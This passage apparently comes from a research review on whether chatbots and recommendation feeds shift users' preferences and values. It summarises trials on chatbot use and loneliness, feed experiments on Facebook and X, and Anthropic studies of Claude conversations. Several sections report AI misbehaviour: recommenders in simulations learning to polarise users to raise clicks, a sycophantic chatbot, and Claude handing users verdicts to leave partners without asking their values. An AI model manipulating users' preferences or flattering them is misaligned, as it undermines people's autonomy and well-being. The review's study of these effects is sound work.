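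Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments, with 944 people in the final analysis. They randomly assigned participants to spend five minutes describing a recent emotional experience to an AI or to another participant. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. They conclude that using AI makes people more likely to choose it again.

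Judging by the group sizes in the paper, about 68% of the people later assigned to the AI had said before the conversation that they would prefer an AI, as had 62% of those later assigned to a person. Talking to the AI raised that share by about 2 points, while talking to a person cut it by about 17. Most of the gap seems to come from people who found a human listener less judgmental than they had feared; their ratings on this rose by 1.23 points on a seven-point scale. The changes over time are only rough estimates, because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger". The difference between the groups is sound, but it reflects the effect of talking to a person at least as much as the effect of talking to AI.

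### Heavier use and loneliness

Participants in the OpenAI trial could talk for longer than five minutes, and their daily averages ranged from about one minute to almost 28. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels on these measures.

This doesn't prove that the extra minutes caused the harm, because the researchers randomised topics and voices but let participants choose how long to chat. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT for longer, and adjusting for a survey from day one wouldn't account for that. A new night shift could likewise reduce someone's time with friends and increase their chatbot use. Overall, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but Fang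 and colleagues note that without a group that used no chatbot, holidays or the season could explain the change.

Longer studies have not settled whether chatbot use leads to isolation or results from it. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) tracked more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year, and the results depended on the measure. With a single question about emotional isolation, more use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness later. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later disconnection. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) analysed 439 people who completed a second survey and found that heavier chatbot engagement was associated with less in-person contact, which in turn was associated with lower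 well-being. The link with in-person contact could also run the other way, because people who see friends less have more time for chatbots.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can't easily make people use a chatbot heavily for years, but they can pay existing users to stop. In a deactivation experiment, researchers randomly choose which users give up the technology, so both groups should have similar shares of lonely and sociable people. Unlike trials with beginners, these experiments can also study people whose routines already include AI, and they will still work when hardly any non-users are left to recruit.

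Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages from other devices. Because the one-day group had also agreed to give up AI, its members should have been less likely to drop out or guess what the researchers hoped to find than a control group that gave up nothing.

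Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (*p* = 0.03). That group also had 0.18 standard deviations more in-person contact. The difference in time spent socialising grew over the two weeks, although the average difference was not statistically significant. Working hours, mood and general well-being did not change detectably. Two weeks after people in the 14-day group could use AI again, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely.

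These effects are small, and the trial has weaknesses. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, though Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they corrected for this. About a fifth of those who finished in the 14-day group broke the rules at least once. Everyone had agreed to stop using chatbots for $40 a week, so the trial probably left out the people most attached to them. Participants also knew what they had given up, so after two weeks some may have reported a fuller social life because they expected one.

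The people who used ChatGPT most each day did not gain the most from stopping, so the results give little support to the idea that each extra minute of AI use makes people lonelier. Gains were larger among people who had held an account for longer.

When participants described how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Because the block had made AI unavailable, this doesn't necessarily mean they valued those people's company more than before. Their behavior after the block ended is more revealing. Two weeks later, the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the one-day group did (by 0.43 standard deviations), but the usage records that 326 participants shared showed no significant difference. The records are noisy, so a modest change in habits remains possible.

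### A new value, a learned fact or a habit?

An adviser is usually a means to something else, so a person can switch advisers without any change in what she wants. Suppose the nurse wants two things from an adviser, to feel understood and to hear candid criticism, and scores each adviser out of 10 on both:

appeal = (weight of understanding × expected understanding) + (weight of candour × expected candour)

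| | Friend | Chatbot | Whom she asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first, with equal weights | 5 + 8 = 13 | 7 + 4 = 11 | Friend |
| She finds the chatbot more understanding than expected | 5 + 8 = 13 | 10 + 4 = 14 | Chatbot |
| Feeling understood comes to count three times as much | 15 + 8 = 23 | 21 + 4 = 25 | Chatbot |

In the second row, she has learned something about the chatbot. In the third, she has changed what she wants from advice, which would be value drift if it lasted. She might also open the chatbot out of habit, because that is what she does after work, even if her scores and weights stay as they were in the first row.

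There is good evidence that people learn from talking to an AI. After five minutes with one, participants in Shi and colleagues' study rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected to. Those who had wanted a human listener now rated the AI about as highly as those who had wanted an AI had expected to.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found a similar pattern when 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned people to a chatbot that used no personal information, one that remembered earlier conversations, or one that used information from a survey. In all three groups, people found the chatbot more competent and useful as the days went by, and they ended the study more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or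 an expert. Comfort with asking humans fell in the first two groups but not in the survey group. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it is hard to know how much of this came from answering the same questions twice.

Such lessons may also be wrong. In a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, 75% of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes later reported following its advice, but doing so did not improve their well-being (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Ibrahim and colleagues found that their sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other chatbots' advice. Its users still rated the conversations as more helpful, perhaps because they mistook agreement for good advice.

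Learning doesn't explain all the effects of weeks of chatbot use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to randomise how strongly it behaved like a friend, for example by claiming feelings or showing personal interest. At first, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. They never rated the friendly versions significantly more helpful. Yet over the month people became sadder about ending the conversations, and their sadness grew faster with the friendly versions. At the end, people who had talked to those versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI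 companionship in future.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern known from research on addiction. About 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the AI while enjoying it less. That looks more like a habit or an attachment than a considered judgement about who gives good advice. But the friendly versions were still somewhat more engaging at the end, so part of the extra demand may have been a reasonable wish for more of something pleasant. The researchers measured this demand as participants left the study, so nobody knows whether it lasted.

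The best hint that chatbot use changes how much people care about something is a side result from Ibrahim and colleagues. People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with others and felt about as well understood by them, so perhaps they had come to expect more understanding from everyone. But the measure was exploratory and the difference was small, and expecting more from conversation doesn't necessarily change how much someone cares about friendship.

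None of these trials included a general values questionnaire like the one Rahman and colleagues used, or asked people before and after what they wanted from an adviser. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 other people, once, how important different kinds of support were to them. They wanted emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI, and practical information about equally from both. A study could ask chatbot users the same questions before and after several weeks of use, alongside a group that used no AI, to see whether the importance they gave each kind of support had changed or only their opinion of the chatbot.

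## Recommendation feeds and what users come to want

The nurse has to think of a question before a chatbot can answer it, but on a social media feed she only has to scroll, because a recommender system predicts which posts, videos or articles she will respond to and puts those at the top. Companies mostly judge these systems by engagement, which means clicks, likes and time spent. A system can raise engagement by predicting better what people like, but also by changing what they like, which would be preference shaping.

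### Why it can pay to change a user

Suppose a system shows a user one item a day for two days, from either topic A or topic B. She clicks on A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.5. Seeing B today raises the probability that she clicks on B tomorrow to 0.9, while seeing A changes nothing.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| A | B | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 |
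| B | A | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |
| B | B | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |

A system that maximises each day's clicks separately shows her A twice. One that maximises total clicks over both days shows her B twice, because this loses 0.1 expected clicks on the first day but gains 0.3 on the second. The second system changes what she clicks on because that is the best way to maximise clicks, which is its only objective.

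The further ahead a system optimises, the smaller the change in users needed to make showing B worthwhile. Over two days, showing B must raise tomorrow's chance above 0.7. Over ten days, anything above about 0.61 is enough if the increase lasts.

A short-sighted system has no incentive to cause the shift, but it can do so by accident. If it shows her B once to test her response, B becomes the better choice from then on, so the system will show her little else.

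### Models with simulated users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system will act on an incentive like this. Their term "auto-induced distributional shift" means any change in an algorithm's incoming data that the algorithm causes. A news recommender can cause one by making readers more interested in what it shows them, or by driving away readers who dislike its choices. If the moderate readers leave, the audience will look more extreme even though nobody's opinions have changed.

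Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a system behaves as if it did not exist, for example because training rewards only immediate results. They tested this with a simple game in which cooperating lowers a learner's score by half a point in the current round but raises it by a full point in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the learners almost never did.

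The researchers then added an outer training loop that ran many copies of the learner side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still trained only on its current score, but copies that tended to cooperate scored better and so spread, and the learners often ended up cooperating. A company that tries several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks would be running a similar selection process, even if each version optimizes only for immediate results.

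In a simulated news service, the outer loop made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn through trial and error to maximise total reward over time. They call it "user tampering" when such a system manipulates people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. Their formal definition compares the trained system with one that would have resulted from the same training if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two would ever recommend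 different things in the same situation, the trained system exploits user tampering. The two-day system meets this definition because it would show A if seeing B did not change users' later preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender on five invented users, who each received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

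With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning who they were. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half mostly left-wing ones. This can increase total clicks. By a rough calculation, showing seven or eight right-wing articles loses about two clicks, but if they raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%, the last 15 recommendations bring in about five more. The system did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whom the polarisation rule did not affect, it recommended what the user already liked.

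A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. So the system could have done about as well without a deliberate polarising phase, but repeated training kept producing one.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before a company releases it. They represented a user's preferences and an item's features as lists of numbers, and calculated the item's value to the user from the two. A platform can't observe preferences, so they trained a model on records of what people had seen and chosen, and used it to simulate how preferences would change under a different recommender.

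They also needed a baseline, because people's tastes change anyway. As a stand-in for "natural" change, they used the preferences that users would develop if recommendations were random. Their penalised system maximises the sum of three scores:

score = value by current preferences + value by starting preferences + value by preferences under random recommendations

A system that satisfies users only by first changing them will do well on the first term and badly on the other two. The table shows how three systems scored:

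| System | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, but what users ended up choosing was worth about nothing by their original preferences. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty largely solved the problem, but engagement fell below even the short-sighted system's level. Carroll and colleagues call this loss of engagement slight, though it might matter more to a company that earns its money from engagement.

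Random recommendations also influence people, so this baseline can flag an unusual shift but can't settle which changes are acceptable.

All the results in these three papers come from simulated users, whom the researchers designed so that their preferences could change. In the simulated news service, every article increased readers' interest in its topic. Carroll and colleagues adapted an economic model in which people adjust their preferences to what they expect to be offered, and they chose a set-up in which some preferences made users easier to satisfy. The papers show that a system can learn to exploit any influence it has on users, but they can't show how much influence real feeds have.

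### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The first large field experiments suggested that feeds had little influence on political attitudes. Academics ran them with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US presidential election.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. But Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge. Removing reshared posts from people's feeds had no significant effect on polarisation either.

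Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the idea that feeds trap people in echo chambers in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. For three months, they reduced how much content 23,377 users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such content made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The reduction had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including ideological extremity and affective polarisation (dislike of people on the other political side).

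*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) reports another experiment from the same election, which removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks. It found no detectable effect on political knowledge or polarisation among 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most of these experiments took something away from people who had used the platforms for years. If a feed changes people early and the change lasts, removing the algorithm later may have no effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test this in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* because in 2023 X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between two feeds. One showed posts in chronological order from the accounts they followed. The other ranked posts by algorithm and added some from accounts they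 did not follow.

The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one. This gave the researchers two experiments in one, since some people had to switch the algorithm on and others had to switch it off. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with similar users who stayed where they were:

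| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

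The first five effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. For example, 25.2% of people who switched it on considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

The effects of switching on and switching off almost certainly differ, although one being significant and the other not doesn't prove this by itself. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, combined attitudes would have moved by −0.12. That is outside the 95% confidence interval for switching off, which runs from about −0.03 to +0.06, judging by the published *p*-value.

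Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people went on to follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservatives and political activists and fewer by news organisations, whose share fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Among people who switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. People who switched it off did not noticeably change whom they followed, so they kept seeing posts from accounts they had followed earlier.

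To separate the effect of follows from that of ranking, the researchers compared what both groups saw, or would have seen, on the chronological feed. The algorithm can't reorder or add posts there, so any difference must come from the accounts people follow. The share of conservative posts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of those who had switched the algorithm on. This analysis used records from a browser extension that only 599 participants ran at the end, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

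This explanation is partly untested. The people who switched the algorithm on never switched it off again, so nobody observed whether they would have kept following their new accounts. Gauthier and colleagues infer that they would have from long-standing users of the algorithmic feed, who differ from people who start out on the chronological feed. The chronological users have chosen their feed, and they are older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that a trait like the desire for control could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

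Policy priorities come closest to the values this research is about, because participants ranked areas such as crime, immigration and inflation by importance. But someone who moves crime up the list may care more about safety, or may just believe that crime is rising because their feed was full of crime stories. The published outcomes don't distinguish between these explanations. A summary by the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

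### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to change the ranking themselves instead of comparing X's own feeds. This meant they did not need the company's permission. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives the details.

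The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three served as a baseline. An LLM checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. One group of X users had these posts pushed far down their feeds, which cut their exposure to them by 91%. Another group saw 23% more of them. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

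The main outcome was how warmly people felt towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. The day after the experiment, those who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare a shift of this size to about three years of the long-run rise in polarisation in the United States. The comparison makes a small shift sound large, and both intervals nearly reach zero.

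Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while scrolling, but these effects were gone by the final survey. The change in warmth might have faded just as quickly, but nobody asked about it again after that day.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment, run around the 2024 election. The researchers used an extension to alter desktop users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 were in a control group. The experiment tested five alternative rankings, one of which replaced political posts with ones that an LLM predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable.

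Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Affective polarisation was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test, and the effect was only just statistically significant. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for partisan violence.

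### Why the experiments disagree

The Meta experiments may have been too short, as some of their researchers suggest. But Piccardi and colleagues found an effect within ten days, and Stray and colleagues did not find a noticeably larger one after altering feeds for six months. Length could still matter for deeper changes that take years.

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect in a study of 23,377 people, but even with that many people they could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The effect on polarisation found later was a quarter of that size, so their experiment could easily have missed it.

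The platforms also differ in how much political content users see. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, but almost half of the posts in both feeds in the X study. The two studies classified posts differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all content from like-minded sources, so much of what they removed was probably not political, such as posts about holidays and children. Piccardi and colleagues removed only the posts most likely to cause hostility, and they excluded anyone whose feed contained very little politics.

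The findings also depend on what researchers measured. X's own algorithm shifted opinions on current news but left affective polarisation unchanged. Reranking hostile posts did change affective polarisation, as it was designed to do. The 2020 experiments mostly measured changes in polarisation and other deep-rooted attitudes, so they may have missed shifts in opinion about current news.

The null result for chronological feeds is probably due in part to what people already followed. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked internal documents, argued in an interview reported by Stars and Stripes (2023) that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed too. She added that Meta had some of its strictest election safeguards in force at the time, so the ordinary algorithm may have been unusually mild.

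The accounts people follow can't explain every result, however. Nyhan and colleagues pushed down posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups that people had already chosen, and attitudes still didn't change. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, removing hostile posts had about as much effect as adding them. Their extension moved posts according to content, regardless of who wrote them, so people couldn't avoid its effects through the accounts they followed. The asymmetry between switching on and switching off therefore seems specific to that particular change to the feed, and doesn't show that a feed's influence is irreversible.

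### Three reasons why clicks change

A platform that sees a user click on more political posts than last year may conclude that she has become more interested in politics. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, warn that repeated choices may reflect a preference she already had, the influence of what she saw earlier, or both. There is also a simpler possibility, which becomes clear if the number of clicks is split into two parts:

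clicks on a topic = number of posts shown × chance of a click on each

A user may click on more political posts only because her feed shows her more of them. If it shows her twice as many and she still clicks on one in ten, her clicks double although what she wants hasn't changed. Exposure and the rate of engagement can also move in opposite directions. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced how much like-minded content people saw, total engagement with it fell, but people became more likely to engage with each post they did see. Someone who looked only at the total might have thought people were losing interest. The higher rate doesn't prove that they wanted such posts more, either, since the ones that still reached them may have been the most appealing.

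A user who becomes more likely to click may have learned what she already liked. Someone who has never watched a woodworking video might click on the first out of curiosity and on the next because she enjoyed it. Her chance of clicking could rise from 0.5 to 0.9, as in the two-day example, while the things she enjoys stay the same. A recommender that helped her discover this has given her a capability gain.

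The remaining possibility is that her wants have changed. A person who used to find political quarrels tedious may come to crave them after a few months of seeing them every day. This change could produce the same rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and it would be value drift if it lasts.

Clicks alone can't separate these explanations. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender can't distinguish them until it shows them an article about national politics, which Alice is more likely to read.

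The accounts that people followed in the X study are better evidence than clicks, because following is a deliberate choice that affects what someone sees later. Comparing chronological feeds also shows that more than the ranking had changed. But people may have followed conservative activists because the algorithm showed them accounts they would always have liked. The shift in opinions was concentrated among Republicans and Independents, which fits this explanation, although the study was too small to compare political groups reliably. Finding accounts they liked would not by itself change people's views on Trump and Ukraine, so those changes need a further explanation, such as new beliefs.

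A better test would offer everyone the same posts after the experiment, to remove differences in exposure. These should be kinds of posts that participants knew well before the experiment, so that they had little left to learn about whether they enjoyed them. Researchers should also ask how much people enjoyed what they chose. If someone clicks more but enjoys it less, like the people who missed their AI companion more while enjoying it less, then learning what they like is an unlikely explanation. Time spent is a poor substitute for asking about enjoyment. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, people spent slightly more time on X but reported slightly worse experiences on social media overall.

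These field experiments also didn't test whether a real recommender had learned to change its users because doing so increased engagement. X's algorithm raised engagement and shifted opinions, but it may have raised engagement just by choosing livelier posts and shifted opinions as a side effect. A platform could check for this by searching its records for recommendations that were likely to reduce clicks at first and increase them later. Even those might be harmless, because a system that is still learning what someone likes also has to show them things they may not click on.

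Of these experiments, only the one by Piccardi and colleagues is known to have measured values as Schwartz's theory defines them. The researchers included questions about personal values in the first survey but not the final one.

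## Value judgements handed to a chatbot in real conversations

Chatbot users often say what they care about, whereas feeds infer it from clicks. Some users also ask the chatbot to decide who is in the right or what ought to matter most. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

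### What makes a value judgement inauthentic

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince him that the land is scrub when it is home to endangered species. It could leave his beliefs accurate but push him, without his noticing, into ranking economic needs above the environment. Or he could keep his accurate beliefs and his own priorities but let the chatbot write a public comment that misstates his position.

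The middle case is an inauthentic value judgement, one that conflicts with the person's own deeper values. Sharma and colleagues understand values much as Schwartz does. If the man still cares more about the forest than about jobs, his judgement on this occasion conflicts with his value hierarchy, but the hierarchy hasn't changed, so this is not value drift. If years of such conversations had made him care more about jobs, the same judgement would fit his new values. The definition doesn't settle whether such a change would itself be inauthentic.

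Deferring to someone else does not by itself make a judgement inauthentic. For example, a patient who follows a doctor's advice may be doing what she wants.

A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a distortion could happen. For value judgements, the sign is a user delegating moral questions to Claude.

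### Rating conversations that nobody reads

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those in which the issue hardly arises, such as requests for help with code, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then followed long written instructions to rate the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe" for each of the three kinds of distortion. It also summarised what the user and Claude had done. Software grouped similar summaries, and the researchers read only descriptions of the groups.

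The instructions include these examples for value judgements:

| Rating | Example |
|---|---|
| None | A user asks about leaving a partner who doesn't share a hobby, and the AI asks what feels true to the user about the relationship |
| Mild | A user asks eight times whether to buy a Honda or a Toyota |
| Moderate | A user wants to study art, and the AI says the parents who prefer engineering are right |
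| Severe | A user asks more than 40 times whether the AI thinks they are a good person |

Agreeing with a judgement the user has already voiced doesn't count. If someone complains about a colleague and Claude only sympathises, the rating should be "none", even if the sympathy strengthens the user's opinion.

To check the ratings, a person labelled 50 of the conversations that users had shared with Anthropic as feedback. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is decent agreement, but severe cases are so rare that small errors matter. Opus rated roughly 700 of the 110,233 conversations as severe for value judgements. If it wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 150, mistakes alone could account for all of them, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. In a separate test, Haiku made errors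 in the other direction, discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

### One conversation in 2,100

A summary of the study by Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
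| Inauthentic value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions at odds with values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Across all severity levels, about one conversation in 50 showed some potential for an inauthentic value judgement. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, about 48,000 would be severe cases.

These rates include conversations about software, which made up around 40% of the total. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions (the figure in Anthropic's chart is nearer 9.5%). The rate was about 5% for health, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software. Neither source gives a rate by topic for value judgements alone.

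In one group of severe cases, users asked Claude about their partners over dozens or hundreds of messages, with questions such as "am I wrong" and "is this manipulation". Claude called the partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave, without asking what the users thought about love or commitment. Some users ended relationships based on these verdicts. In another group, about affairs, Claude described spouses as "emotionally dead" and the affair as "choosing authenticity", again without asking what the user believed about fidelity.

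In a third pattern, people sent former partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude, then immediately regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me".

In nearly all the conversations with moderate or severe potential for inauthentic value judgements, users asked the chatbot for its judgement, and they rarely disputed it. Velez and colleagues tested a quite different situation, in which a chatbot covertly tried to persuade users who had asked for something else.

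### No before and after

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no case in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that was not their own. They don't find this reassuring, because the method depends on what users say in the same conversation. A user who has adopted Claude's judgement, such as a low opinion of her husband, has no reason to complain about it.

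The larger difficulty is that a conversation's rated potential to distort someone's values may not match whether those values change at all. Someone may ask Claude forty times whether she is a good person and believe none of the answers. But the neutral chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment shifted people's reported priorities, and Opus would probably have rated those conversations "none". Anthropic's example of an inauthentic value judgement is a person who starts to value titles and pay above the creative work they really care about. That resembles the shift Rahman and colleagues measured, and a rating based on delegation would tend to miss it.

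The analysis also treats each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a user who asked for a moral verdict was still relying on it days later, or whether repeated requests changed what the user cared about.

### Why users liked these conversations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations with such feedback, from late 2024 to late 2025. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential got a thumbs up more often than average.

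When there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, approval fell below average. This is partly a result of the method, though Anthropic's summary presents it as a reversal once people have acted. The main sign of such a case was that the user expressed regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to praise it. The researchers also never found a real example to test their classifier for adopted value judgements. For distorted beliefs, where the signs didn't depend on regret, approval stayed above average.

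It is unclear how the same users would have rated a less directive answer, but the pattern is plausible given Ibrahim and colleagues' findings on flattering chatbots in their randomised trial.

Companies that train chatbots on such ratings could end up rewarding answers that take over people's decisions. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over and had the preference model choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. The answers it chose were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so the preference model did little to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

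### The rise during 2025

In the conversations with feedback, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to the new models, partly because it happened over several months rather than all at once at the release.

The people who gave feedback may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to talk about their troubles. The rate could also rise because other kinds of conversation became less common. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations involve someone handing over a personal decision, and 400 are complaints about faulty code. If better models halve the complaints, those 20 conversations are now out of 800, and the rate rises from 2% to 2.5% even though people hand over personal decisions as often as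 before.

People discussed personal topics more often as the year went on, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the rate also rose within those topics.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of the users it sampled in March and April 2026 were asking what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship dilemmas, and in a stress test it was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. Other parts of the training also changed, so the dilemmas may not account for all of the improvement. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

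### The values Claude brings to a conversation

When users hand a value judgement to a chatbot, the answer depends on which considerations the chatbot raises. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues examined these considerations in 308,210 Claude conversations from February 2025, all on subjects that called for interpretation more than facts. They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to guide Claude's reply. They used a Claude model to identify these values and found 3,307.

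The most common values were those of a good assistant, such as helpfulness (in 23% of conversations), professionalism (23%) and transparency (17%). Others depended on the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" appeared far more often in relationship advice than elsewhere.

A chatbot that mentions boundaries whenever a user describes a demanding relative adds a consideration that favours the user's own interests. This could have contributed to the shift towards personal focus in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, but it can't explain most of that shift, because boundaries have little to do with success and status.

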